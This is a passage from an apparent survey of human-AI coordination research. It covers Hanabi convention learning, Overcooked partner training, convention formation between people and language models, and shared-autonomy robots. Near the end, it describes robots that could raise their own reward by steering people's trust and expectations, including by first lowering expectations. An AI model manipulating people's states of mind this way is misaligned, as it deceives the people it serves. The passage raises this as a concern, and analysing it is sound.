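Other-Play needs a list of symmetries. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) instead controls what agents infer from past moves. The agent interprets every earlier move as if a fixed base policy π₀ had made it, and assumes that both players will follow the policy π₁ that it is learning from then on. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes the belief as

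B(τ | τⁱ) = P(τ | τⁱ, π₀)

where τⁱ is everything player i has seen and done, and τ is the full history, including the hidden cards.

In the red card example, if π₀ chooses legal moves at random, the partner is almost equally likely to name red whatever the card's rank, so the update leaves the belief that the card is playable at about 2/7.

Suppose that during training the partner has started to name red only for playable cards. In ordinary Q-learning, the agent tries playing the card, it turns out to be a 2, and the reward raises the value of playing after a red hint. The convention takes hold. Off-belief learning ignores the real card when it computes this value. It draws a substitute history from the belief, simulates the move there, and uses the result as its target:

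target = r(τ̃, a) + γ · (value of continuing with π₁), with τ̃ drawn from B

The substitute card is a red 2 only two times in seven. However reliable the partner's hints have become, playing the card scores 2/7 of a point on average and loses a life five times in seven, so the agent has no reason to adopt the convention.

In one version of the method, a trained network supplies the substitute histories, so the belief is learned in the sense that nobody writes out the probabilities. But the learned belief still depends on a hand-designed assumption that the partner moves at random. The designer chose this assumption knowing that it is false about the agent's actual partner.

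The benefit is that separate runs with the same π₀ lead to the same policy, as *Off-Belief Learning* proves. The paper reports 20.92 points in self-play without any conventions. Designers can then repeat the process, using the finished level-1 policy as π₀ for level 2, and so on. Level-1 agents tend to hint at playable cards, because literal information about those cards is useful. If they did so at the 60% and 10% rates above, a level-2 agent would believe the red card playable with probability 0.71. Repeating the process therefore brings conventions back, but they develop from the same starting point in every run.

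The shared starting point helps level-4 agents only with partners who also have it. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that these agents scored 24.2 with copies of themselves and 23.9 with separately trained level-4 agents. With a mixed pool of other agents, some of them very weak, they scored 13.5, while an Other-Play agent scored 16.4.

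### The convention gap

A fall in score with a new partner shows that an agent relied on some convention, but not which one. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced a more direct measure. For every card a player plays, they compute the exact probability that it will fail, given only the hints' literal content and the visible cards. Then

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

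The red card has a literal failure probability of 71%. If players who take such risks fail only 5% of the time, the gap is 66 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. In over two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points. A positive gap is therefore evidence that the partner's choices carried extra information. But a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap, so it doesn't prove that the player and partner share a convention.

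*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used the measure to compare off-belief agents with people. The human data are 9,017 plays from 425 games on hanab.live, a website whose players publish and teach a system of conventions.

| Players | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
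| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier, yet they fail less often than level-1 agents. Level-5 agents have a habit of playing a card immediately after their partner names its colour. If the hints are read literally, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time, but they fail 0.8% of the time. This habit accounts for about three quarters of the gap between level 5's expected and actual failure rates. A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level-5 agents average about 24 points, and the people in this sample average 18.5.

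The habit hurts play when the partner doesn't share it. When a level-5 agent plays with a level-1 agent, its failure rate after colour hints rises to 13.3%. The pair averages 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 that two level-1 agents average.

People's larger gap comes mostly from one rare situation, in which a hint points to one card and the player plays another. Hanabi players teach one such move, called the finesse, in which the partner may hint at a card that can't be played yet and the player infers that the missing card is in an agreed position in their own hand. After a colour hint on a different card, the gap is 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. In the clearest cases, people played a card that no hint had ever touched. These plays should have failed 69.6% of the time but failed 5.7%.

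In situations that people and agents both encounter often, people are not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2, so further levels may not help. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a fixed base policy may be unable to express indirect hints. A random partner's hint about one card gives almost no information about another, and each level builds on the behavior of the level below. If they are right, the designer's choice of base policy still limits the agents four levels later.

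They also tested which habits the level-5 agents depend on by blocking certain kinds of play and making the agents take their next-best move. Blocking any frequent play lowers the score somewhat, so they compared the results with random blocking at the same rate. Blocking the category that contributed most to the gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, compared with 0.27 for random blocking. Blocking the top eight categories together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the drops from blocking each one separately add up to only 0.77.

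The likely reason is that the agents have substitutes for a banned convention. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped them from playing a card straight after a colour hint, the agents often played such cards a turn later, and their score fell by 2.03 points. When they were forbidden to play any card known only by its colour, it fell by 5.77 points. The agents could not retrain, and those that could would probably lose less. A designer who wants to remove a convention that people find confusing may have to remove several others with it.

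The partner's design also affects how people play. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 earlier games in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based agents. Two of the agents chose hints to prompt particular actions from the person, and the third, Outer, did not. People took similar literal risks with all three, about 38% to 41%, but they failed 14.4% and 17.6% of the time with the first two agents and 34.4% with Outer. The difference also appeared when the same people played with more than one agent.

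Cards that no hint had touched were especially troublesome. When human pairs played them, they failed 22.3% of the time, far below the 68.5% expected from literal information alone. People playing with the rule-based agents failed 84.3% of the time, above the expected 72.2%. Some of these people may have been responding to indirect hints that the agent never intended.

### People with a learned and a rule-based partner

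Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches directly in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. SmartBot follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. The learned agent was an Other-Play agent with the extra prediction task. The researchers expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to prefer it, because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

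Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. Each learned the rules, played a practice game, and played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers balanced the order of the agents across participants and did not tell them which agent they were playing with. After every game, participants rated twelve statements, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", on a seven-point scale. They filled in a workload questionnaire after each set of three games, and at the end answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

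Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), though people scored higher in their second set of games than in their first. Participants favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about the agents' qualities, including which one they trusted more, which they understood better and which was the better player. They were split on the eighth question, about workload. Comments suggested that the learned agent was sometimes less work because people had given up on it, and one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

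All three participants who reached 24 points with the learned agent still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points in three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot.

The difference was larger among experienced players. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the learned agent much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts recognize familiar situations and rely on their usual responses, which stop working with an unpredictable partner. They also point out that Other-Play assumes a partner who has prepared for strangers in the same way. Human players, however, usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss them afterwards.

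This study is good evidence that people can dislike a learned partner that scores as well as a designed one. It is weaker evidence about learned partners in general, because it tested only one agent of each kind. With 29 participants, it could also have missed a moderate difference in score.

### What later Hanabi experiments found

In the 2025 experiment by Siu, Peña and colleagues, 241 people each played with two agents chosen at random from eight. They played four games with each agent, the first of which didn't count. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, so people don't dislike all learned agents as they did the earlier one. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings, which is less favourable to SmartBot than the 2021 result. But with 28 possible pairs of agents, only about nine people would have compared these two directly.

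The team's score correlated only weakly with the ratings, at 0.35, or 0.20 without an agent that moved at random. Without the random agent, an agent's average score with other kinds of AI agent had no significant correlation with the ratings. People minded visible mistakes. Participants could press a button whenever a move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the agent had information showing that the card wouldn't fit. A simple hand-written filter could prevent some of these moves, as the 2021 paper had already suggested.

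In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) replaced human players with networks that imitate them, so that researchers could run many more games. They trained the networks to copy the moves in 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the copied style. The resulting "human proxies" chose the same move as the human player 63% of the time in games they had not seen. Other researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with the proxies, where a game scores 0 if the players lose all three lives. They may train the agent only on a small public set of human games, which includes 1,858 two-player games.

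| Training method | Human games used | Average score with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
| Best response to a copy of human play | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Population training | None | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 |
| Copy improved through self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 |
| Copy of human play alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning ranked first without using any human data. But a best response to a copy of human play trained on the full data set scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other (22.76). The advantage of off-belief learning therefore holds when human data are scarce. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, scored 5.43, or 9.91 when given a description of the human conventions, but these scores don't show how current models would perform.

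The challenge doesn't repeat the 2021 comparison, because it includes no rule-based agent and its proxies have no preferences to report. The proxies may also lack some human habits. Fukushima and Puphal found that networks trained to copy human games kept the conventions people share with off-belief agents but lost the distinctively human ones, such as indirect hints. Dizdarević and colleagues leave testing their proxies with real people to later work.

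### Overcooked: training with copies of people

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that agents trained through self-play cooperate badly with people in Overcooked. An agent trained only with copies of itself learns a fixed routine, such as always passing on the left, and relies on its partner to know the matching part.

Their remedy was to record people playing, train a network to imitate their moves (behavioural cloning), and make this clone the partner in the game. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second agent to play as well as possible with the clone. Because the clone never changes, training the second agent is an ordinary single-agent problem, like each turn in Yuan and colleagues' alternating training.

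The same method produced the second-best score with the human proxies. A clone can be a useful training partner even if it plays badly itself. In Hanabi, a clone made from 1,858 games scored only 2.12 with the proxies, but an agent that trained with such a clone scored 19.41. Clones make mistakes in positions that human players rarely reach, and a capable partner can often steer the game away from those positions. These Hanabi scores may overstate how well the method works, because the proxies were also developed from clones of human play.

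The clone is still a fixed partner model. An agent trained with it learns to play with the people in the recordings, and if a new person plays differently, the mismatch has the effects described earlier for misspecified models.

### Training with a population

Fictitious co-play, which DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no recordings of people. It first trains several self-play pairs from different random starts and saves a copy of each agent at several stages. The early copies stand in for unskilled partners, and the different starts supply different habits. A new agent then trains with the whole population P:

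π* = argmax over π of E_{π′ ~ P} [ J(π, π′) ]

Siu and colleagues describe training an agent with partners saved from other runs as effective with people in Overcooked. In Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues trained an agent this way, using 144 partners from 36 runs, and it scored only 14.01 with the human proxies.

The lever game may help explain the difference. Every self-play agent in a population chooses some 1-point lever, so the new agent never meets a partner who chooses the 0.9 lever and never learns its advantage. With a single try, it can only guess which of the nine 1-point levers its partner prefers. If the game allowed repeated tries, it could copy the partner's first choice. Overcooked is closer to the repeated game, because a person who walks towards the onions shows what they are doing. A wrong guess there wastes a few seconds, while in Hanabi three wrong guesses end the game.

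Later methods try to make the population of training partners more varied. Some reward agents for varied behaviour, and others look for agents that play well with themselves but badly with each other, which forces them into different conventions. None of these methods guarantees that the population includes agents that play the way people do.

### Inferring the partner's strategy during play

An agent trained with many partners still has to work out which kind it has met. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) makes this step explicit in a system called TALENTS. One network compresses each stretch of play from recorded games between artificial agents into a short list of numbers, and a second network uses those numbers to predict the player's next moves. Players who behave alike end up with similar numbers, and a clustering method groups them into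 strategies that nobody defined in advance. A cooperating agent then trains with partners generated from each cluster and learns to adjust its preferences among actions accordingly.

During a game with a new partner, each cluster predicts the partner's next move, and the agent shifts its belief towards the clusters that predicted well. People change strategy partway through, so the agent updates its beliefs with a rule called fixed share. In its standard form, the rule multiplies the belief in each cluster by how well that cluster predicted the move, rescales the results, and then spreads a small fraction α of the total evenly over all clusters.

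Suppose a partner can follow one of two strategies, cooking or delivering, and the agent assigns 99.99% probability to cooking. The partner then switches to delivering and makes moves that are each eight times as likely under delivering as under cooking. With Bayes' rule alone, the agent needs five such moves before it rates delivering as more likely. With α = 0.1, the probability of delivering never falls below 5%, so it passes one half after two moves. The drawback is that the agent never becomes completely certain, even when the partner doesn't switch.

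TALENTS learns its partner model, but its designers chose the form of the belief update and its built-in expectation of change. They tested it in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three cooking stations and time limits on orders, and report that it outperformed earlier methods both with unfamiliar agents and with people in an online experiment. Its clusters of partner strategies come entirely from games between machines, so it will assign a person whose strategy is unlike any of them to the nearest one.

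TALENTS adapts to its partner, which is not always best for the team. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) points out that the usual training populations consist of partners who never adapt. An agent trained with them learns to follow and never discovers that some partners would accept a better plan. Similarly, a new cook might adopt an inefficient division of work that the others in the kitchen would have been willing to change.

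ConventionPlay therefore trains with partners of differing flexibility. It first trains ordinary self-play agents, records how well every pair scores, and groups agents with similar results into conventions. It then trains adaptable partners that can each follow only some of those conventions. The final agent trains with these partners and has to find out which conventions each one can follow.

Whether such probing is worthwhile depends on how likely the partner is to follow. In a hypothetical game, one convention is worth 10 points and another 6, and the partner starts with the second. If the agent tries the first and the partner can't follow, the pair loses a point and returns to the second, scoring 5. If the partner can follow with probability p, trying the first has an expected score of 10p + 5(1 − p), which exceeds 6 when p is above 0.2. An agent that always follows its partner would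 score 6 even if the partner could easily have switched.

Sriraman and colleagues report that their agents did better than agents from earlier methods, including fictitious co-play, when paired with artificial test partners that could follow several conventions. A human partner, however, may see a probing action as a mistake, and participants in the Hanabi experiments judged apparent mistakes harshly.

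## Conventions formed between people and machines during interaction

The Hanabi and Overcooked agents learned most of their conventions before they were paired with a new partner. People often form new conventions within a few minutes of starting a task. A machine that could do this would depend less on having trained with the right kind of partner.

### How people settle on names

In a repeated reference game, the same two people play many rounds with the same objects, so the speaker describes each object several times. Researchers often use tangrams, abstract figures built from simple shapes, because they have no standard names. A speaker might start with "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and need only "martini" after three to six repetitions. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019), which released an open corpus of such games, found that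 speakers tend to drop whole modifying phrases at once rather than scattered words.

The short name is specific to the pair who developed it. In a 1992 experiment, Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds. Speakers returned to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. Listeners misunderstood only about 2.3% of the time, so speakers judged well how much each partner needed to hear. Psychologists call these temporary, partner-specific names conceptual pacts, and many reserve "convention" for what a whole community shares. By the broader definition used so far, a pact is a convention between two people.

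Conventions can spread from one pair of people to another. In a 2010 study, Nicolas Fay and colleagues had people in groups of eight play a drawing game with every other member in turn. Players started afresh with their first few new partners, but with later partners their first drawings looked more and more like those they had settled on before. The study had only four groups, so it is weak evidence of how fast conventions spread.

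### One partner and everyone else

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain both patterns with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which keeps beliefs at two levels. The lower level, φₖ, is what each word means to partner k. The upper level, Θ, is what the agent expects words to mean to people in general. After a set of rounds Dₖ with partner k, the agent updates both:

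P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

The first factor, the likelihood, comes from the rational speech act model. The second links the agent's expectations about each partner to its expectations about the community, so an agent that knows nothing about a partner uses what it expects of everyone. The rule is hand-designed, but the agent uses it to learn meanings that no designer listed as correct.

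An example shows how the levels differ. Suppose a name for some figure is either common, used by 80% of people, or rare, used by 20%, and a speaker considers both equally likely. The speaker expects the first partner to use the name with probability 0.5. If that partner does, the speaker knows this about the partner, but the probability for the next stranger rises only to 0.68. It rises to 0.76 after two such partners and 0.79 after three. Expectations about strangers therefore change slowly, as they did in the groups of eight.

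The model also explains why first descriptions are long. In one simulation by Hawkins and colleagues with two objects, the speaker knows two words that each have a 55% chance of meaning the target to the listener and otherwise mean the other object. One word alone misleads the listener 45% of the time. Using both misleads the listener only if both are taken the wrong way, which happens about 20% of the time. In about half of cases the words contradict each other and the listener learns nothing, but that is less harmful than a false belief.

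The speaker's value function is the logarithm of the listener's belief in the target, minus a penalty for each word. If a misled listener still gives the target a 1% chance, the second word raises the expected logarithm by about 0.80. With the weights used in the simulation, the penalty per word is equivalent to about 0.32, so the speaker says both words. Once successful rounds have raised the speaker's confidence in each word to 95%, the second word adds only about 0.15, and the speaker drops it. Over 1,000 simulated pairs, the average description shortened from about 1.5 words to about one.

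A misunderstanding is harder to learn from, because the two players draw different conclusions. If the speaker says "martini" for figure A and the listener picks figure B, the speaker has evidence that the listener uses the word for B, while the listener has evidence that the speaker uses it for A. Each may then adopt the other's usage, and they misunderstand each other again. Hawkins and colleagues give older rounds less weight, so that early mistakes have less influence over time.

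*A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) gives a machine listener its own method for tracking the names a partner uses. It covers only the listener, and most recent work on machine speakers uses language models.

### Whether language models shorten their messages

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested whether five then-current language models form pacts in games with four similar photographs and six repetitions. As a listener, GPT-4 improved much as people do. As speakers, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on, and the other two models mostly repeated themselves, even though a language model can keep the whole conversation in its input. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude came close to the human pattern only when the prompt told them to shorten their messages and reuse words from earlier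 ones. Hua and Artzi consider such a prompt too specific to this game to be a general solution.

In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) took 2,000 television scripts and found places where a character mentions something at length and later refers to it more briefly. They trained two small open models to prefer the full version for the first mention and the brief version for the later one. They then tested the models in a game played entirely with words, where the speaker had to describe everyday objects without naming them.

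| Speaker | Characters per message, first repetition | Characters per message, sixth repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Gemma | 42.1 | 31.0 |
| Trained Llama | 48.4 | 41.6 |
| People | | 17.3 |

The listener, another language model, became more accurate as the trained models' messages got shorter, and ended close to its accuracy with the untrained models' longer messages. The human figure slightly overstates people's performance. Hua and colleagues excluded the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the rules required it.

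The scripts give examples of people shortening their language, but a model can also learn to do this from reward. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a speaker model played repeated games with a listener model. The speaker produced four descriptions of each target, and training favoured the shortest one that worked. If the descriptions had 12, 7, 5 and 3 words and only the three-word one failed, the speaker would learn to prefer the five-word description to the other three.

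The trained speaker then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while the listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, listeners also responded 52% faster with photographs and 35% faster with tangrams. The speaker's reward combined success and brevity, and both parts mattered. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate but used far more words, and its messages grew by 7% over the game. Its reward did not favor shorter messages, as was also the case for the neural codes that gave frequent inputs the longest messages. A speaker trained only for brevity often failed to get its meaning across.

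Vaduguru and colleagues always had the model speak and the person listen, with only four images to choose from. Forming a convention is harder when the model and the person each both speak and listen.

### Mixed pairs

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. Each pair described the same ten tangrams in each of five blocks, and the partners swapped the roles of speaker and listener every round. After each round, both saw the target and the listener's choice. The 109 human participants did not know whether their partner was human.

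| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Pairs of GPT-5 copies started badly but then overtook pairs of people, while barely shortening their descriptions. Mixed pairs also improved, but they finished below the level at which pairs of people had started. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described the arrangement of triangles and squares. Mixed pairs often failed to adopt a name that the person had offered. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse a description that had worked than one that had failed. With a copy of itself, it was more likely to reuse descriptions that had worked.

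In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and to shorten its descriptions over time. Messages in the mixed pairs became as short as those between people. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed well below that of human pairs. When copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt were paired with each other, they were brief and accurate. Jones and colleagues conclude that the ability to form conventions is a property of the pair, not the individual. Partners who see different things in the same figure have less common ground for agreeing on a name, however well each can remember and repeat one.

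The copies of GPT-5 may not have formed conventions at all. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with 42 pairs of people in another tangram game. The copies found the target in 95% of rounds and used about 129 words a round, while people succeeded in nearly all rounds with about 21. The researchers then built artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another pair about the same figure at a similar stage. The overlap in wording fell sharply in the artificial pairs of people, because the players had not developed their names for the figures together. It stayed the same in the artificial pairs of GPT-5 copies, so each copy would have used much the same words with any other copy.

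This test weakens the case for treating overlapping words as evidence of a convention between language models. It does not weaken the evidence from accuracy, which Jones and colleagues saw rise from 56% in the first block to 86% in the second. That rise is harder to explain without some learning from the shared rounds.

Shorter messages are also weak evidence of a convention. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 89 pairs, covering every combination of people and GPT-5.2, matched pictures of 12 baskets over four rounds. Each partner remained either the describer or the listener throughout, and the two could discuss each basket freely. When both partners were people, accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points a round while they used fewer words. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, its descriptions also became shorter,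 but accuracy fell by about 15 points a round. The prompt had asked for concise messages, and the model dropped words without making sure that its partner could still identify the baskets. When the person described and the model listened, accuracy showed no clear trend.

Pairs of GPT-5.2 copies also lost about 5 points of accuracy a round, unlike the GPT-5 copies in Jones and colleagues' study. The two results don't contradict each other, because Zeng and colleagues used a different game and turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick. Newer versions of both models may do better. In all three studies, the models knew the task and spoke fluent English but still rarely arrived at the brief, shared names that people find within minutes.

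### Learning a control mapping from the user's commands

A robot or a computer may have to learn what a person's gestures mean with no common language to start from. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, propose a way to do this without asking the user for labels, rewards or even the purpose of the task. They assume that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive, and they score an interface by the mutual information between the user's command x and the change it causes, from state s to state s′:

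I(x; (s, s′)) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′)

The score is H(x) − H(x | s, s′), where H(x) is the uncertainty about the user's next command and H(x | s, s′) is the uncertainty that remains once the change from s to s′ is known. If a user gives four commands equally often, H(x) is 2 bits. If each command causes a different movement, the movement reveals the command and the score is 2 bits. If two of the commands cause the same movement, the score is 1.5 bits. The score is 0 if the interface ignores the user, or if a frustrated user gives the same command every time.

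Learning then takes four steps, repeated until the interface works well or time runs out:

1. The program picks a mapping from commands to actions, at random to begin with.
2. The user tries to do the task with it for ten attempts.
3. A neural network estimates the mutual information from the recorded commands and changes.
4. An optimizer uses all the scores so far to choose the next mapping.

The formula captures less than its motivation suggests. If every command causes a different movement, H(x | s, s′) is zero however confused the user is, so a scrambled keyboard can score as well as an ordinary one. In practice, the program estimates the score from a few attempts, and the network may learn more easily from consistent behaviour. The case for the method therefore depends on whether the estimates track performance. In 540,000 recorded steps from earlier studies with keyboards and eye gaze,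 the estimates tracked performance in four of five tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.43.

In a lunar landing game, a good assistant often overrode the user's commands to prevent a crash, which made the commands look ineffective and gave the assistant a low score. The score correlated positively with the assistant's quality only when Reddy and colleagues measured the effect of a command at the end of the game instead of one step later. Someone has to choose that delay, so the method needs some knowledge of the task.

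Twelve people then used the method to move a cursor with a mouse whose direction the program had rotated by an unknown angle. In under 30 minutes, the learned interface let them reach targets much faster than random rotations did. For most users, it settled near either no rotation or a half turn, which people can reverse in their heads. An engineer would have chosen no rotation at the start, but the study did not compare the learned interface with that hand-designed mapping. Learning makes more sense where no mapping is obvious, such as steering the lunar lander with finger positions. The only person tested on that task was one of the researchers, an expert, who after 200 attempts usually avoided crashing and sometimes landed.

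### Learning signals for the user

In *LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023), the machine signals to the person. The interface has information the person lacks, such as where a lost phone is, and has to convey it with lights, sounds or pressure. It has no access to the person's plans for using this information. The interface trains three neural networks together. The first chooses a signal x from the state s and the hidden information θ. The second is a partner model that predicts the person's action from the state and the signal. The third is trained to recover θ from the predicted actions.

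Training minimizes the sum of two squared differences, one between the person's action and the action the first two networks predict, and the other between the true θ and the third network's estimate. This pushes the interface towards signals that lead people to act differently when the hidden information differs. Training gives recent rounds more weight because the person is also learning.

Suppose the interface shows blue when the phone is on the right and red when it is on the left, but the person goes left for blue and right for red. The person walks away from the phone every time, but their movements reveal its position perfectly, so the training objective is satisfied. The interface creates a consistent code, but only the person can tell that something is wrong, so they have to work out which color means left and which means right.

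In an online test of LIMIT, 37 people guessed a phone's position from two coloured bars. They were more accurate with LIMIT's signals than with those from a random formula, but the interface had finished learning beforehand and did not adapt to them. In person, eleven others used interfaces that did adapt. They moved a robot arm in response to musical notes, walked around a room following two strips of lights, and corrected a robot's path by feeling air bags inflate. Christie and Losey compared LIMIT in these tasks with an optimizer that was given the person's goal. In the light task, people ended closer to the target with LIMIT. In the note and air-bag tasks, they were about equally accurate with either method but moved less and finished sooner with LIMIT. They also rated its signals as more consistent and easier to understand.

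LIMIT beat a method that had more information, which is a good result. But both methods had first been trained with simulated people, and the study again had no hand-designed interface to compare them with. Christie and Losey argue that fixed signals force everyone to learn one convention, even though people read signals differently. That is plausible, but most people might have learned a fixed rule, such as higher notes for further right, within ten rounds.

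### Keeping the task apart from the convention

What a pair learns together is more useful if some of it carries over to other partners and tasks. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, separate what an agent has to learn into a part that depends on the rules of the task and a part that depends on the partner's conventions. A basketball player who joins a new team still knows how to dribble but has to learn the team's hand signals. If the same team tries a new drill, a raised hand can still mean "pass".

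They show that, under some assumptions, the rule-dependent part is a sufficient statistic for the distribution of best responses across partners. It contains all the information about the task needed to determine which strategies suit which partners, so the agent need not study the rules again for each new partner. The division resembles the two levels of Hawkins and colleagues, but their upper level represents what partners have in common, while the rule-dependent part represents what the task requires of any partner.

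An agent that learned a separate policy for each of ten partners in each of six tasks would need 60 policies. If it could separate conventions cleanly from tasks, it would need only ten convention parts and six task parts. But some conventions don't separate cleanly. For example, a trained pair's habit of reserving "blue" for the blue sphere depends on which other objects are on the table. The partners could carry over their way of reasoning about alternatives more than the word itself.

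### Who adapts to whom

So far, the machine has done much of the adapting, but its way of doing the task may be better than the one its partner prefers. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) handles such cases with the bounded-memory adaptation model, by Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues, which assumes that people respond only to the last few steps of the interaction. At any moment, the person follows a mode, such as passing an obstacle on the left. The parameter α, the person's adaptability, describes how inclined they are to switch to the robot's mode when the two disagree. The robot can't observe α, so it keeps a belief about it.

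Suppose, for example, that people switch with a probability of either 0.8 (the adaptable type) or 0.2, and the robot considers both types equally likely. The robot gains 3 points if they pass on the right and loses 1 point for each attempt to persuade the person, so an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1/3. At first the chance is 0.5, so the robot pulls to the right. If the person keeps going left, the robot's belief that they are adaptable falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The chance that another attempt will work falls to 0.32, so the robot gives way.

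*Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) describes the same policy as suggesting efficient strategies that the user may not know, and complying if the user insists. It starts from the assumption that the user is fully adaptable. It also warns that users can lose trust in a robot that never complies, and may then stop using it.

A robot of this kind treats insistence as evidence about the person's character, though it could equally be evidence about the task. Someone who keeps going left may know that the floor on the right is wet. In an assistance game, the robot would treat that choice as evidence about the reward. Here the designers supply the reward, and the robot is certain that right is better. A robot uncertain about both α and the reward would face the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because a stubborn person and a well-informed one may act alike.

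The robot could also try to change the person. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes robots that estimate a person's trust, comfort and expectations, and choose actions partly for their effect on these. For example, a robot might slow down to win back trust. Its reward has one part for the task and one for the person's satisfaction, so it can raise its own reward by altering the person's state of mind. The paper calls this problem "influential inseparability" because whatever lets a robot influence someone for the better also lets it influence them for the worse.

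One concern is that a robot might learn that it can please people by exceeding low expectations, and could then lower their expectations first. Tsoi and colleagues reply that robots affect people's minds whether or not anyone models it, and that an explicit model at least gives designers something to examine and restrict. That is a fair reason to measure the influence but a weaker one to include satisfaction in the reward, because a robot can track a person's trust without being rewarded for raising it.

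The evidence that such steering works is preliminary. Students were instructed to drive a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently while others, who did not know the instructions, watched and rated it. The ratings correlated with the instructed competence at 0.69, which is unsurprising, since a robot that performs badly is likely to make a bad impression. The students controlled the robot throughout, so the study does not test whether a robot could learn to manage people's impressions by itself.

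## Learned components inside a designed structure

Hand-written goals and partner models become impractical as tasks grow, and a fully learned agent may depend on habits that a new partner doesn't share. Some systems partly avoid both problems by keeping a designed calculation, such as a tree search, and training neural networks to supply the quantities that are too hard to specify by hand. The table lists the parts of three such methods.

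| Method | Designed | Learned | Data for the learned parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistanceZero | The assistance game and the tree search | Beliefs about the goal, predictions of the person's actions, a policy and a value function | 18 recorded building sessions, a collection of houses and about 8 million steps of simulated play |
| Human-regularized search | The search and a penalty for moves that people rarely make | A model of human play, a value function and, in Hanabi, beliefs about hidden cards | Recorded human games, about 240,000 for one Hanabi agent |
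| BEPAL | The list of facts that agents must predict during training | The belief and the policy | Simulated games in which the trainer can see everything |

### A building task with too many goals to list

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up an assistance game in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person can see the plan. Both can place and break blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A correct placement or removal earns both players 1 point, and an incorrect one loses them 1 point. The houses come from an earlier collection built by people, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

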